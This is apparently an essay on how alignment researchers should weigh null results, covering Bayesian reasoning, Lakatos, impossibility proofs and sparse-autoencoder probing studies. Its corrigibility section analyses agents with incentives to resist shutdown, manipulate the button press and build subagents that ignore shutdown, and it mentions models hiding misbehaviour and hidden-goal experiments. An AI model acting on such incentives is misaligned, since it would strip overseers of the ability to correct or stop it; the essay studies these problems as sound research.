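| Suitable task | The task was too easy, too hard or beside the point | Show that some method, even one that cheats by using the answers, beats the baseline on it |
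| Fair baseline | The baseline had data or computing power that it wouldn't have in practice | Match both, and get the technique's supporters to approve the baseline before the run |
| Transfer from present models to later ones | The technique needs abilities that present models lack | Say in advance which abilities, and test again when models have them |

A baseline can mislead in either direction. For example, a badly tuned one can make a useless technique look good. The choice of baseline matters a lot for sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a model.

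OpenAI's midtraining experiment shows how a check can rule out excuses for a null result. The training documents changed the models' answers to questions that closely resembled them, so a bug that stopped the training from having any effect can't explain the null result on realistic tests. The team listed most of the remaining excuses.

We can calculate the value of these checks. Leaving transfer aside, suppose that each of the other five assumptions independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true (the numbers are again made up). Suppose also that the test succeeds only if the technique works and all five assumptions hold. The chance that all five hold, and so that the test is fair, is $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent. If the technique had a 30 per cent chance of working before the test, a null result lowers that to 15 per cent. It also lowers the probability that the test was fair, from 59 to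 50 per cent.

An enthusiast who starts out 90 per cent sure that the technique works should, by Bayes' rule, still give it a 79 per cent chance after the same null result, and should be 87 per cent sure that something was wrong with the test. If checks raise the probability of each assumption from 90 to 98 per cent, the null result lowers the technique's chance of working to 4 per cent for the first team and 46 per cent for the enthusiast. Careful checks can therefore make a failure more informative than a longer discussion afterwards can.

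### When a repair is legitimate

Karl Popper thought that scientists should make this kind of blame-shifting difficult. On his account, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong, and a good theory makes risky predictions and survives serious attempts to refute it. Researchers make a risky prediction when they claim that a technique will halve the rate of deceptive answers on a particular test, but not when they say only that it is a promising direction.

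Even a claim of misalignment can be impossible to refute. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that if nobody specifies the developer's intention before the outcome, almost any harm can later count as unintended. Misalignment would then explain every failure, and no experiment could test for it.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. A null result supports the claim that a technique doesn't work. If the technique did work, the strong test in the earlier calculations would have contradicted that claim 80 per cent of the time, but the weak test would have done so only 30 per cent of the time. Both tests are equally severe on the claim that the technique works, because a useless technique fails either of them 90 per cent of the time.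 An experiment can thus be quite good at showing that something works and very poor at showing that it doesn't. Many pilot studies are probably like this, so there is reason to run them but not to expect much from their failures.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who worked in Popper's department in London, objected that good scientists often keep theories that Popper would call refuted. The planet Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, astronomers tried the same repair and proposed a planet called Vulcan. There was no such planet, and the anomaly remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

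Nobody could have distinguished these two repairs by logic alone. Lakatos, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, instead judged a whole *research programme*, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, scientists may change the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around this core. A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something surprising and some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing.

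In alignment, a legitimate repair therefore has to predict something new as well as explain the failure. Suppose the midtraining team now claims that the documents would work if the model read them earlier in training. This predicts that moving the same documents, in the same quantity, will improve the realistic scores. If the scores improve, the repair was progressive. If they don't, and the team then says that the documents weren't varied enough, and after that that the model was too small, these changes to the protective belt only shield the idea from refutation. Some repairs deserve little credit even when they succeed. Almost everyone would have guessed that "it will work better with more data", and Lakatos wanted predictions that didn't already follow from rival programmes or common sense.

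Lakatos had a separate complaint about theoretical work, where there may be nothing to observe. Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, and Lakatos accused him of ending up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each solved sub-problem looked like progress, but the programme was moving away from its original question. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new one was more interesting. A programme degenerates when it solves only problems it created itself. A theoretical alignment agenda could easily do this for years without anyone noticing.

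The usual reply to demands for stopping rules is that such rules would also have ended good research programmes. Copernicus's astronomy is the standard example. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Astronomers looked for this shift, called parallax, for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published in 1543, but it was too small for their instruments to detect until 1838. By then they had long accepted that the earth moves. A rule of dropping a theory at its first failed prediction would have made them give up one of the most important ideas in astronomy.

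In a 1973 radio lecture, Lakatos argued that "one must treat budding programmes leniently", because they may need decades before they produce anything. He thought supporters could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, provided that they "keep the record public". But Copernicus is remembered because he was right, and the early failures of forgotten programmes would have looked much the same. Lakatos set no time limit on leniency. His method could also misjudge a programme badly. In 1974 his colleague Urbach used it to argue that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating. Thirteen years later, Flynn published evidence of large rises in scores between generations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

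This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the defence. If a young programme should continue after its first failures, those failures don't change the default decision, so by the reasoning of the previous section they have no decision value. A team can't honestly ask a funder for patience if an early experiment fails and also promise that the same failure will be decisive.

### Present models and later ones

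The transfer assumption is the hardest of the six to check, because the systems that most worry alignment researchers don't exist yet. A technique may fail today because current models are too weak for it, or it may work today and fail on stronger models.

How much a failure with today's models counts against a technique depends largely on whether the technique relies on a model's abilities or on its limitations. If a technique asks one model to find hidden flaws in another's work, a small model may fail because it is too weak to see them, and a larger one may succeed. But if a technique relies on a person noticing misbehaviour by reading what the model does, and this fails with today's models, it will probably fail worse with models that are better at hiding things.

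Some techniques could work better or worse with more capable models. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. A test may fail because the debaters are too weak, but stronger debaters may worsen the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw in an argument too long for anyone to check. A null result on present models is therefore weak evidence about later ones until someone finds out which of these effects caused it.

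Doubt about whether results transfer to later models can make an otherwise excellent experiment worthless. Suppose the team cares only about later models. It thinks a technique that works now has a 50 per cent chance of working on them, and one that fails now has a 20 per cent chance. If the prior that the technique works now is 30 per cent, its chance of working later is 29 per cent. A null result from the strong test lowers the chance that it works now to about 9 per cent, but the chance that it works later only to 23 per cent. At the payoffs used earlier, continuing is worthwhile above 20 per cent, so the team carries on, as it would have done without the test. The null result is therefore worth nothing, compared with 0.39 when only present models mattered.

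People in the field disagree sharply about how often this happens. In one forum exchange, a machine-learning researcher predicted that he would find almost any experimental result more informative about alignment than would a typical person at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The researcher thought people at MIRI would consider almost all such results too uninformative to be worth the effort, and he offered to bet on this or to pick experiments that would reveal the disagreement.

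A participant who knew MIRI's thinking largely agreed with the prediction and gave two reasons. MIRI's researchers trust reasoning from first principles more, and they are less confident that patterns that have held in AI for decades will hold for much more capable systems. He imagined Yudkowsky correctly predicting an experiment's outcome, a colleague telling him he should now be more confident, and Yudkowsky replying that he had already been confident enough. If Yudkowsky couldn't predict the outcome, he would often say that it wouldn't carry over to later systems anyway.

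The machine-learning researcher disagreed that experiments are either predictable or irrelevant. His counterexample was whether larger models handle inputs unlike their training data better or worse than smaller ones do. Specialists would have disagreed about the answer, and he had wrongly expected larger models to do worse. He thought the result was informative because it showed that networks generalise more on their own than he had believed. He also expected the trend to reverse eventually, and wanted to know when.

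Another participant, who took MIRI's side, replied that he would have learned nothing about alignment from either answer. A system with general intelligence will be good at applying its abilities to new situations almost by definition. He worried that its good behaviour would carry over less well than its abilities, and the experiment didn't measure that. But he was interested in a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that trained a model to avoid violence. Testing the model on unfamiliar cases might reveal what it had learned in place of "nonviolence", and he considered this a small piece of the real problem.

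Neither side is unreasonable, but conservation of expected evidence applies to both. Someone who discounts good results on current models also has to discount most bad ones, unless the technique fails because of a problem that would be worse in stronger models.

No present experiment can remove the transfer excuse, but a team can make it harder to use. The team could predict that its technique will start to beat the baseline once models reach a certain score on another test. If the next generation of models reaches that score and the technique still fails, the team can no longer use the excuse. The team could also run the technique on several existing generations and see whether it improves relative to the baseline. Both checks assume that abilities improve fairly smoothly, which MIRI's researchers are reluctant to accept.

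### What a proof rules out

An impossibility proof has its auxiliary assumptions written out as premises, and its result can't be due to buggy code, badly tuned settings or random noise. If the proof is valid, it rules out every method that satisfies those premises, including methods nobody has thought of. The dispute is then about whether the premises describe the systems people care about, rather than whether the test was fair. Computer scientists often try to prove impossibility for the easiest version of a problem, because the result then covers the harder versions too.

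One good example is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out what someone wants by watching what they do. If it worked, an AI could learn human goals without anybody writing them down. But people make mistakes. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and misjudge the odds, or may just enjoy lotteries. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether enough observation could tell such explanations apart.

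Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a *reward function* $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. This behaviour is the person's *policy*, $\pi=p(R)$. They generously assume that the AI already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation can't help, and all that remains is to split $\pi$ into $p$ and $R$.

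Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy $\pi$. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore places no limit on what the person might want. The possible loss is large, because whatever the AI does, it falls short under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The obvious reply is that such planners are silly, and that a sensible AI would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit the behaviour perfectly. Applied to the lottery player, they are:

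- He wants nothing at all, and his planner makes him act as he does whatever the reward.
- He is perfectly rational, and at every moment he wants to do exactly what he is doing, including lose.
- He is perfectly *anti*-rational. At every moment he wants to avoid what he is doing, and he always picks the worst action by his own standards.

All three are very simple. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour. Applying one to the other gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the absurd pairs. If $K$ stands for complexity and $c$ for the length of those extra lines, then

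$$K(\text{absurd pair})\le K(\text{simplest pair})+c$$

A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule them out. It also can't tell a person's real goals from their exact opposite. If $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does for any reward what $p$ would do for its negative, and the minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give reasons to think that the reasonable explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, but leave this as a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases has to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The main result holds even if the conjecture is false, because the reasonable explanation would be at best about as simple as the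 absurd ones.

The proof depends on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest possible code, but they would already have to know that explanation. A more important limit is that the theorem covers only methods that use nothing beyond behaviour and simplicity. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share further assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a minimal set. Their proof doesn't show how large that set would be or whether anyone could state it precisely.

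This negative result is far more useful than a report that some inverse reinforcement learning system performed badly. Supporters of such a system could have blamed too little data or too small a model. The proof shows that more data or a larger model would not have been enough, and what kind of addition is needed.

### The shutdown button

A less clear-cut example comes from work on *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that accepts correction by its developers. An agent that pursues almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a *utility function*, a numerical statement of an agent's goals, that would remove this reason. They had five requirements:

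1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, then acts again. It has a normal utility function $U_N$ and a shutdown utility function $U_S$. If it simply switches from $U_N$ to $U_S$ when someone presses the button, its incentives depend on how much it gains by shutting down. If it gains too little, it has reason to keep people away from the button. If it gains too much, it will want the button pressed, and might do something alarming to get the programmers to press it.

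*Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, tries to balance the two. After a first action $a_1$, the agent's utility is $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and $U_S+f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a_1]-E[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1]$$

The adjustment adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent shuts down on command and won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a button press.

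They also proved that the balancing causes a new problem. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If this takes even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it, however bad the consequences would be according to $U_S$. The adjustment fully compensates the agent for any harm it does to its own ability to shut down, so the fourth requirement fails completely.

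The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. Suppose instead that it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility *given that nobody presses it* is 10, and the adjustment gives the agent 10 after tails as well. So it builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. It would also remove a device that pressed the button after heads, which breaks the second.

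These proofs refute one way of combining two utility functions. Soares and colleagues took them as a sign that perhaps no simple combination of this form would work, but they didn't prove that, much less that corrigible AI is impossible. They thought the agent might stop managing the news if it reasoned about hypothetical outcomes differently. The problem with new agents looked harder to them, because it comes from the balancing itself. They also left open how much effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour, and what "shutting down" means for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

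The paper makes a small version of the defence when it warns early on that its attempts will "fail in enlightening ways". The claim holds up well here, because later researchers used the specific faults the paper found. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) used a different model, in which an AI tries to serve a human whose goals it doesn't fully know, and found the same failure to preserve shutdown in the new agents an AI builds. *Human Control* (2023) worked out conditions under which utility indifference does secure a weak form of obedience. One is that the human can still shut down the system, including any agents it has built, whatever the system did earlier. This assumes away the fault that Soares and colleagues identified, but a designer at least knows what other safeguards would have to provide.

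Other researchers changed the method or the requirements. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes giving up indifference. The agent would prefer that nobody press the button, but would have duties not to interfere and to comply. The difficulty is then stating these duties without loopholes and training the agent to follow them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to meet the first three requirements and the last, with an extension for the fourth. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps *should* encourage people to stop it. Lakatos would ask whether this last change makes the problem more relevant or just easier. The reason given is good, so the change looks like more than an attempt to rescue the project.

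Soares and colleagues also wrote something close to a stopping rule, saying that failure to produce corrigible agents seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". They set no date and didn't say how many failed attempts it would take. When their own attempts failed, they recommended more research. That was probably right for a first paper, but it shows that a rule without a threshold restricts researchers very little.

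### The claim that alignment is "not solvable"

Recent impossibility claims are much broader. Großmann argues that alignment is "not solvable" even when someone can state precisely what an AI should do, and supports this with results from computer science. One is Agarwal's 2026 proof about checking whether a system has some non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. This problem is NP-hard for simple feed-forward neural networks, so, on the usual assumptions, no method can solve every case quickly. It is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, which means that no method can always give the right answer, however long it runs. Agarwal also shows that no finite number of observations can certify such a property in general if the range of inputs is unlimited.

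The premises only partly match real AI systems. Undecidability requires unlimited memory or running time, and real models have neither. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens has about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible full-length inputs. The problem is decidable because one could in principle check them all, but nobody could do so in practice, so its decidability doesn't help a developer.

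NP-hardness is about worst cases. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as allocating resources, can take exponentially long on specially constructed inputs but is fast on nearly all the inputs people meet in practice. Developers also choose what they build. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely write programs that provably stop. The theorems therefore rule out a universal checker for arbitrary systems, but not a system designed to be easy to check. Today's large language models are not designed that way.

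The premise about "every possible input" also sets a stricter standard than most engineering does. If a model behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen real uses, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. At a billion uses a day, that would still allow up to a million failures a day, which supports Großmann's warning that rare failures add up at scale. The estimate also doesn't hold if people deliberately search for inputs that cause failures, because their inputs are not a random sample.

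Großmann concedes most of this. He says these are worst-case results that don't cover every restricted system, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. His considered position is that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, which is much easier to defend than the claim that alignment is "not solvable". A system can be aligned even if nobody can prove it.

The verification theorems are also poor evidence about how hard alignment is. They apply equally to other non-trivial properties, such as always making legal chess moves, and they would be true whether alignment is easy or nearly hopeless, so in the earlier calculation they multiply the odds between those two possibilities by about 1. A company should drop any plan to permanently certify whatever model it trains, but the theorems don't rule out training a model that behaves well. The company will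 need some other kind of evidence that it has succeeded.

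## Experiments on sparse autoencoders

Some researchers have hoped to find evidence of good behaviour inside language models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. Few of them mean anything on their own, because each one helps to represent many unrelated things. A common explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers in the list, and so stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, the directions overlap, but this does little harm because only a few concepts are relevant at any moment.

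A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds $x$ from the few entries that aren't:

$$x\approx\hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, $z_j$ is the strength of that direction in this activation, and $b$ is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

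$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers call a direction together with its strength a *feature*. They don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should find. People, or another language model, read the passages in which a feature is most active and give the feature a label such as "legal terminology".

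A *linear probe* is simpler but needs labelled examples. For example, given activations from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, it learns one weight for each number in the activation vector, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. It finds a single direction for a single concept, which someone must choose in advance.

The most ambitious hope was that sparse autoencoders would give a complete inventory of a model's concepts, in which an overseer could spot deception that nobody had thought to look for. A more modest hope, which people can test today, was that a probe using only a few meaningful features would cope better with unfamiliar cases, because it has less room to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

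### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders but couldn't tell how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of a different kind of test, reasoning that if the technique was ever going to help with ambitious tasks, it should already make something useful possible, or at least come close to simpler methods. They also gave a version of the defence, saying that even a failed attempt would leave a benchmark for later autoencoders. But a successful attempt would have left the same benchmark, just as it would have left trained staff and reusable code.

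The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, such as asking it to play a character. Others included an instruction that made the prompt harmless, such as to count the words in the text.

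For the main test, the team assembled 3,850 *out-of-distribution* examples, which differ in kind from the training data. They came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks that the training set didn't contain, along with new innocent instructions, such as a request for synonyms. A probe that had only learned to recognise the training jailbreaks would do badly on them.

The score was the chance that a probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A dense linear probe, which uses all the activations, scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, where the team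 had predicted they would do better.

Smith and colleagues then checked an auxiliary assumption. They had trained their autoencoders on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations, so the autoencoders might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new autoencoders on chat data from scratch gave much the same result, as did several other variations.

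Another experiment showed that the autoencoders were losing relevant information. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat x$ instead of the activations $x$ themselves. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt. Out of distribution, the score fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with the chat-trained ones. With the original autoencoders, the probe therefore put nearly one out-of-distribution pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for a probe trained on $x$.

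The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One of the features that best separated the two training datasets detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. The dense probe therefore benefited from data that the autoencoders had helped to clean, and might otherwise have learned to rely on the same differences.

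The team offered several explanations for the failure:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. Even a perfect autoencoder would then have no small set of features for it.
- It may be such a combination, but the autoencoder may have learned the component concepts badly or missed some of them.
- Accidental patterns in the data may have features of their own, just as clear as the meaningful ones, so a probe with few features has no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

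If the first explanation is right, the technique may have a fundamental problem, or people's idea of harm may be fuzzy. If the second is right, better autoencoders could succeed. If the third is right, removing the misleading features by hand could help, though the team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data. Smith and colleagues guessed that a mixture was responsible. They also candidly said they had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task, and this doubt makes the null result weaker evidence.

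### The parallel studies

At about the same time, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on a Llama model. To imitate someone choosing tools, they tried five ordinary methods on the raw activations for each dataset, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes added to the options, which should raise the test score if autoencoders are useful.

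With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. This was unsurprising, so Kantamneni and colleagues turned to conditions in which they expected autoencoders to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave autoencoder probes a meaningful average advantage. On eight datasets with altered test examples, ordinary logistic regression generalised better. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French text, where it wasn't active on the phrase at all.

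Several early gains shrank or disappeared when the comparison became fairer. Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that use each feature's highest value in the prompt. When Kantamneni's team tried this, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes outperformed the competing probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the competing probes used only the last token. Once the team added a baseline that also used the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

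The same thing happened with dataset errors. A feature for ungrammatical text revealed many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and logistic regression then revealed them too. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single feature was still a considerably better classifier of grammaticality than logistic regression.

Two other studies tried to change a model's behaviour instead of reading its activations. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. Setting the relevant features to zero didn't work. Pushing individual features to negative values made the model unable to answer some of the biology questions, with little damage elsewhere. But removing several topics at once required changing several features, which caused side effects at least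 as large as those of an existing method.

Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025) tested *steering*, which means altering a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders there too. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than autoencoder probes did.

### How separate null results add up

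Google DeepMind's team described its own findings as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It moved most of its effort away from improving sparse autoencoders because the parallel studies agreed with these findings and clear successes were rare. The few successes measured against proper baselines came mostly from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for searching text).

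A simple model with made-up numbers shows why this reasoning can be sound. Suppose a team thinks sparse autoencoders are equally likely to be a big step forward or a niche tool. Suppose also that they would lose to a good baseline on half of all tasks if they are a big step forward, and on 85 per cent if they are a niche tool. A single null result multiplies the odds of a big step forward by 0.5/0.85, which lowers its probability from 50 to 37 per cent. At the payoffs used earlier, the team should continue as long as the probability is above 20 per cent, so no single null result would change its decision on its own. If the studies are independent, a second null result lowers the probability to 26 per cent and a third to 17 per cent, at which point the team should stop.

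But the real studies weren't independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both probing studies. Arthur Conmy worked on DeepMind's probing and on the unlearning study, and all three studies used Gemma models. More importantly, every study began with a concept that somebody had already chosen. Even if sparse autoencoders are a big step forward, a shared flaw may make them fail all such tests, such as the wrong kind of task or a fixable fault in current autoencoders. The table shows the probability that sparse autoencoders are a big step forward for different chances of a shared flaw. If they are, their chance of failing any one test is 50 per cent throughout.

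| Evidence so far | No shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw | 30% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One null result | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Two | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Three | 17% | 23% | 34% |
| Four | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| Four, and few clear wins elsewhere | 4% | 8% | 16% |

In the right-hand column, the team learns no more from four null results than from one. A flaw shared by all the tests would produce a long run of failures, so each failure after the second makes it slightly more likely that the technique is good and the tests are bad. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared flaw, four null results leave the team almost exactly undecided.

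The scarcity of wins decides the result in both columns. The bottom row is based on a 30 per cent chance that wins would be this rare if autoencoders were a big step forward, and a 90 per cent chance if they were a niche tool. Researchers who believed in the technique could pick the tasks that suited it best, and had good reason to publish any success. A poor choice of tasks might explain four failures, but it doesn't easily explain why enthusiasts found so few successes. A fault in current autoencoders could explain both, so 16 per cent is probably too low.

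In a discussion under the DeepMind post, Nanda gave as a third reason that autoencoders kept turning out to have defects. For example, a general feature may stay inactive when a more specific feature activates in its place. Such defects make failure on practical tasks less surprising and more likely to be due to the technique itself.

### What a strong baseline counts against

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the same discussion that a strong baseline should lower people's confidence in both sparse autoencoders and interpretability generally. If a simple method does what a sparse autoencoder did, the autoencoder's achievement was less impressive than it seemed. Fewer tasks then need any understanding of a model's internals, he said, so there is less reason to invest in interpretability.

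How much each of these applies depends on the baseline. In an experiment Marks helped run, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped, but an ordinary search of the training data by meaning later worked well too. Marks thought this counted almost entirely against the need for interpretability, because the search doesn't look inside the model. When linear probes found the same errors in datasets as autoencoders had, he thought this mostly moved credit from one interpretability method to another.

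Marks thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from DeepMind's null result. He counted the linear probe as a baseline from outside interpretability, because a probe that only sorts prompts into harmful and harmless doesn't help anyone understand the model. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether autoencoders had found the model's real concepts. He had seen no strong reason to expect that such classifiers would generalise better.

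Another commenter made a similar objection, supposing that the model's own concept might be "schmarmful" intent, an invented category that nearly always coincides with what people call harmful intent. An autoencoder that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still score worse than a probe trained on people's labels. A fairer test might measure how well the autoencoder predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

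Nanda accepted that the choice of tasks could have been much better. But he argued that if the case for autoencoders is that they are useful, they should be useful for detecting harmful intent, which people care about. He would have been happy with a result slightly below the probe's, and took the size of the gap to mean that the autoencoders hadn't found the right concepts.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. The null result is nearly decisive for a company choosing a monitor for harmful prompts, and the most useful finding is that linear probes work very well and take little compute. The result is much weaker evidence for someone who wants to understand a model's reasoning. The defence tends to obscure this difference, since "we learned that the technique doesn't work" can refer to either claim.

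### Scores that near-random features can match

Supporters of sparse autoencoders could still point to good scores on the field's standard tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether those scores mean much. They first created artificial activations, each a vector of 100 numbers made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features. They set four leading types of autoencoder to look for exactly the right number of features.

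In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations reasonably well, accounting for about 71 per cent of their variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others found three of the 3,200. These results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing almost all the true features, although this didn't happen with every design. Missing the rare features may matter most to a safety team, since a model's signs of deception would probably be rare too.

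Korznikov's team then used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions that had parts fixed at or near random values. The near-random versions scored 0.87 for how easily a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making precise edits to a model's factual answers.

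These figures make the comparison look more damning than it is. The strongest of the near-random versions could move each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. Versions with completely fixed random parts did worse on several tests, scoring about 0.6 on reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for full training. Still, if a barely trained autoencoder gets nearly the same interpretability score as a good one, the score is weak evidence that an autoencoder is good. Korznikov and colleagues described their work as a critique of how the field evaluates autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their results make the earlier successes less convincing but don't add another failure on a practical task.

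### What the null results left open

The studies by DeepMind, Kantamneni, Farrell and Wu all tested whether sparse autoencoders can detect or control a concept that someone has already named. They provide much less evidence about whether autoencoders can discover concepts that nobody had thought of. Nanda made this distinction in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that autoencoders were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than probes and simple steering when researchers already knew the concept they wanted.

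The question-mark feature in DeepMind's own data is a small example of discovery. Researchers studying why models make things up came across a more interesting one, a set of features that seemed to show whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Strengthening or weakening these features could make the model invent answers about unfamiliar things, or respond that it didn't know the answers to easy questions. This tested the researchers' interpretation better than checking whether a label was plausible, because the interpretation predicted a change in behaviour.

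Marks valued a different use, in which researchers know about an unwanted influence on a model but have no labelled data that isolates it. In one experiment, he and others used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so Marks became less confident that using features would succeed on harder cases. His argument that such cases exist remains plausible, but somebody has to find one in which the simple method fails.

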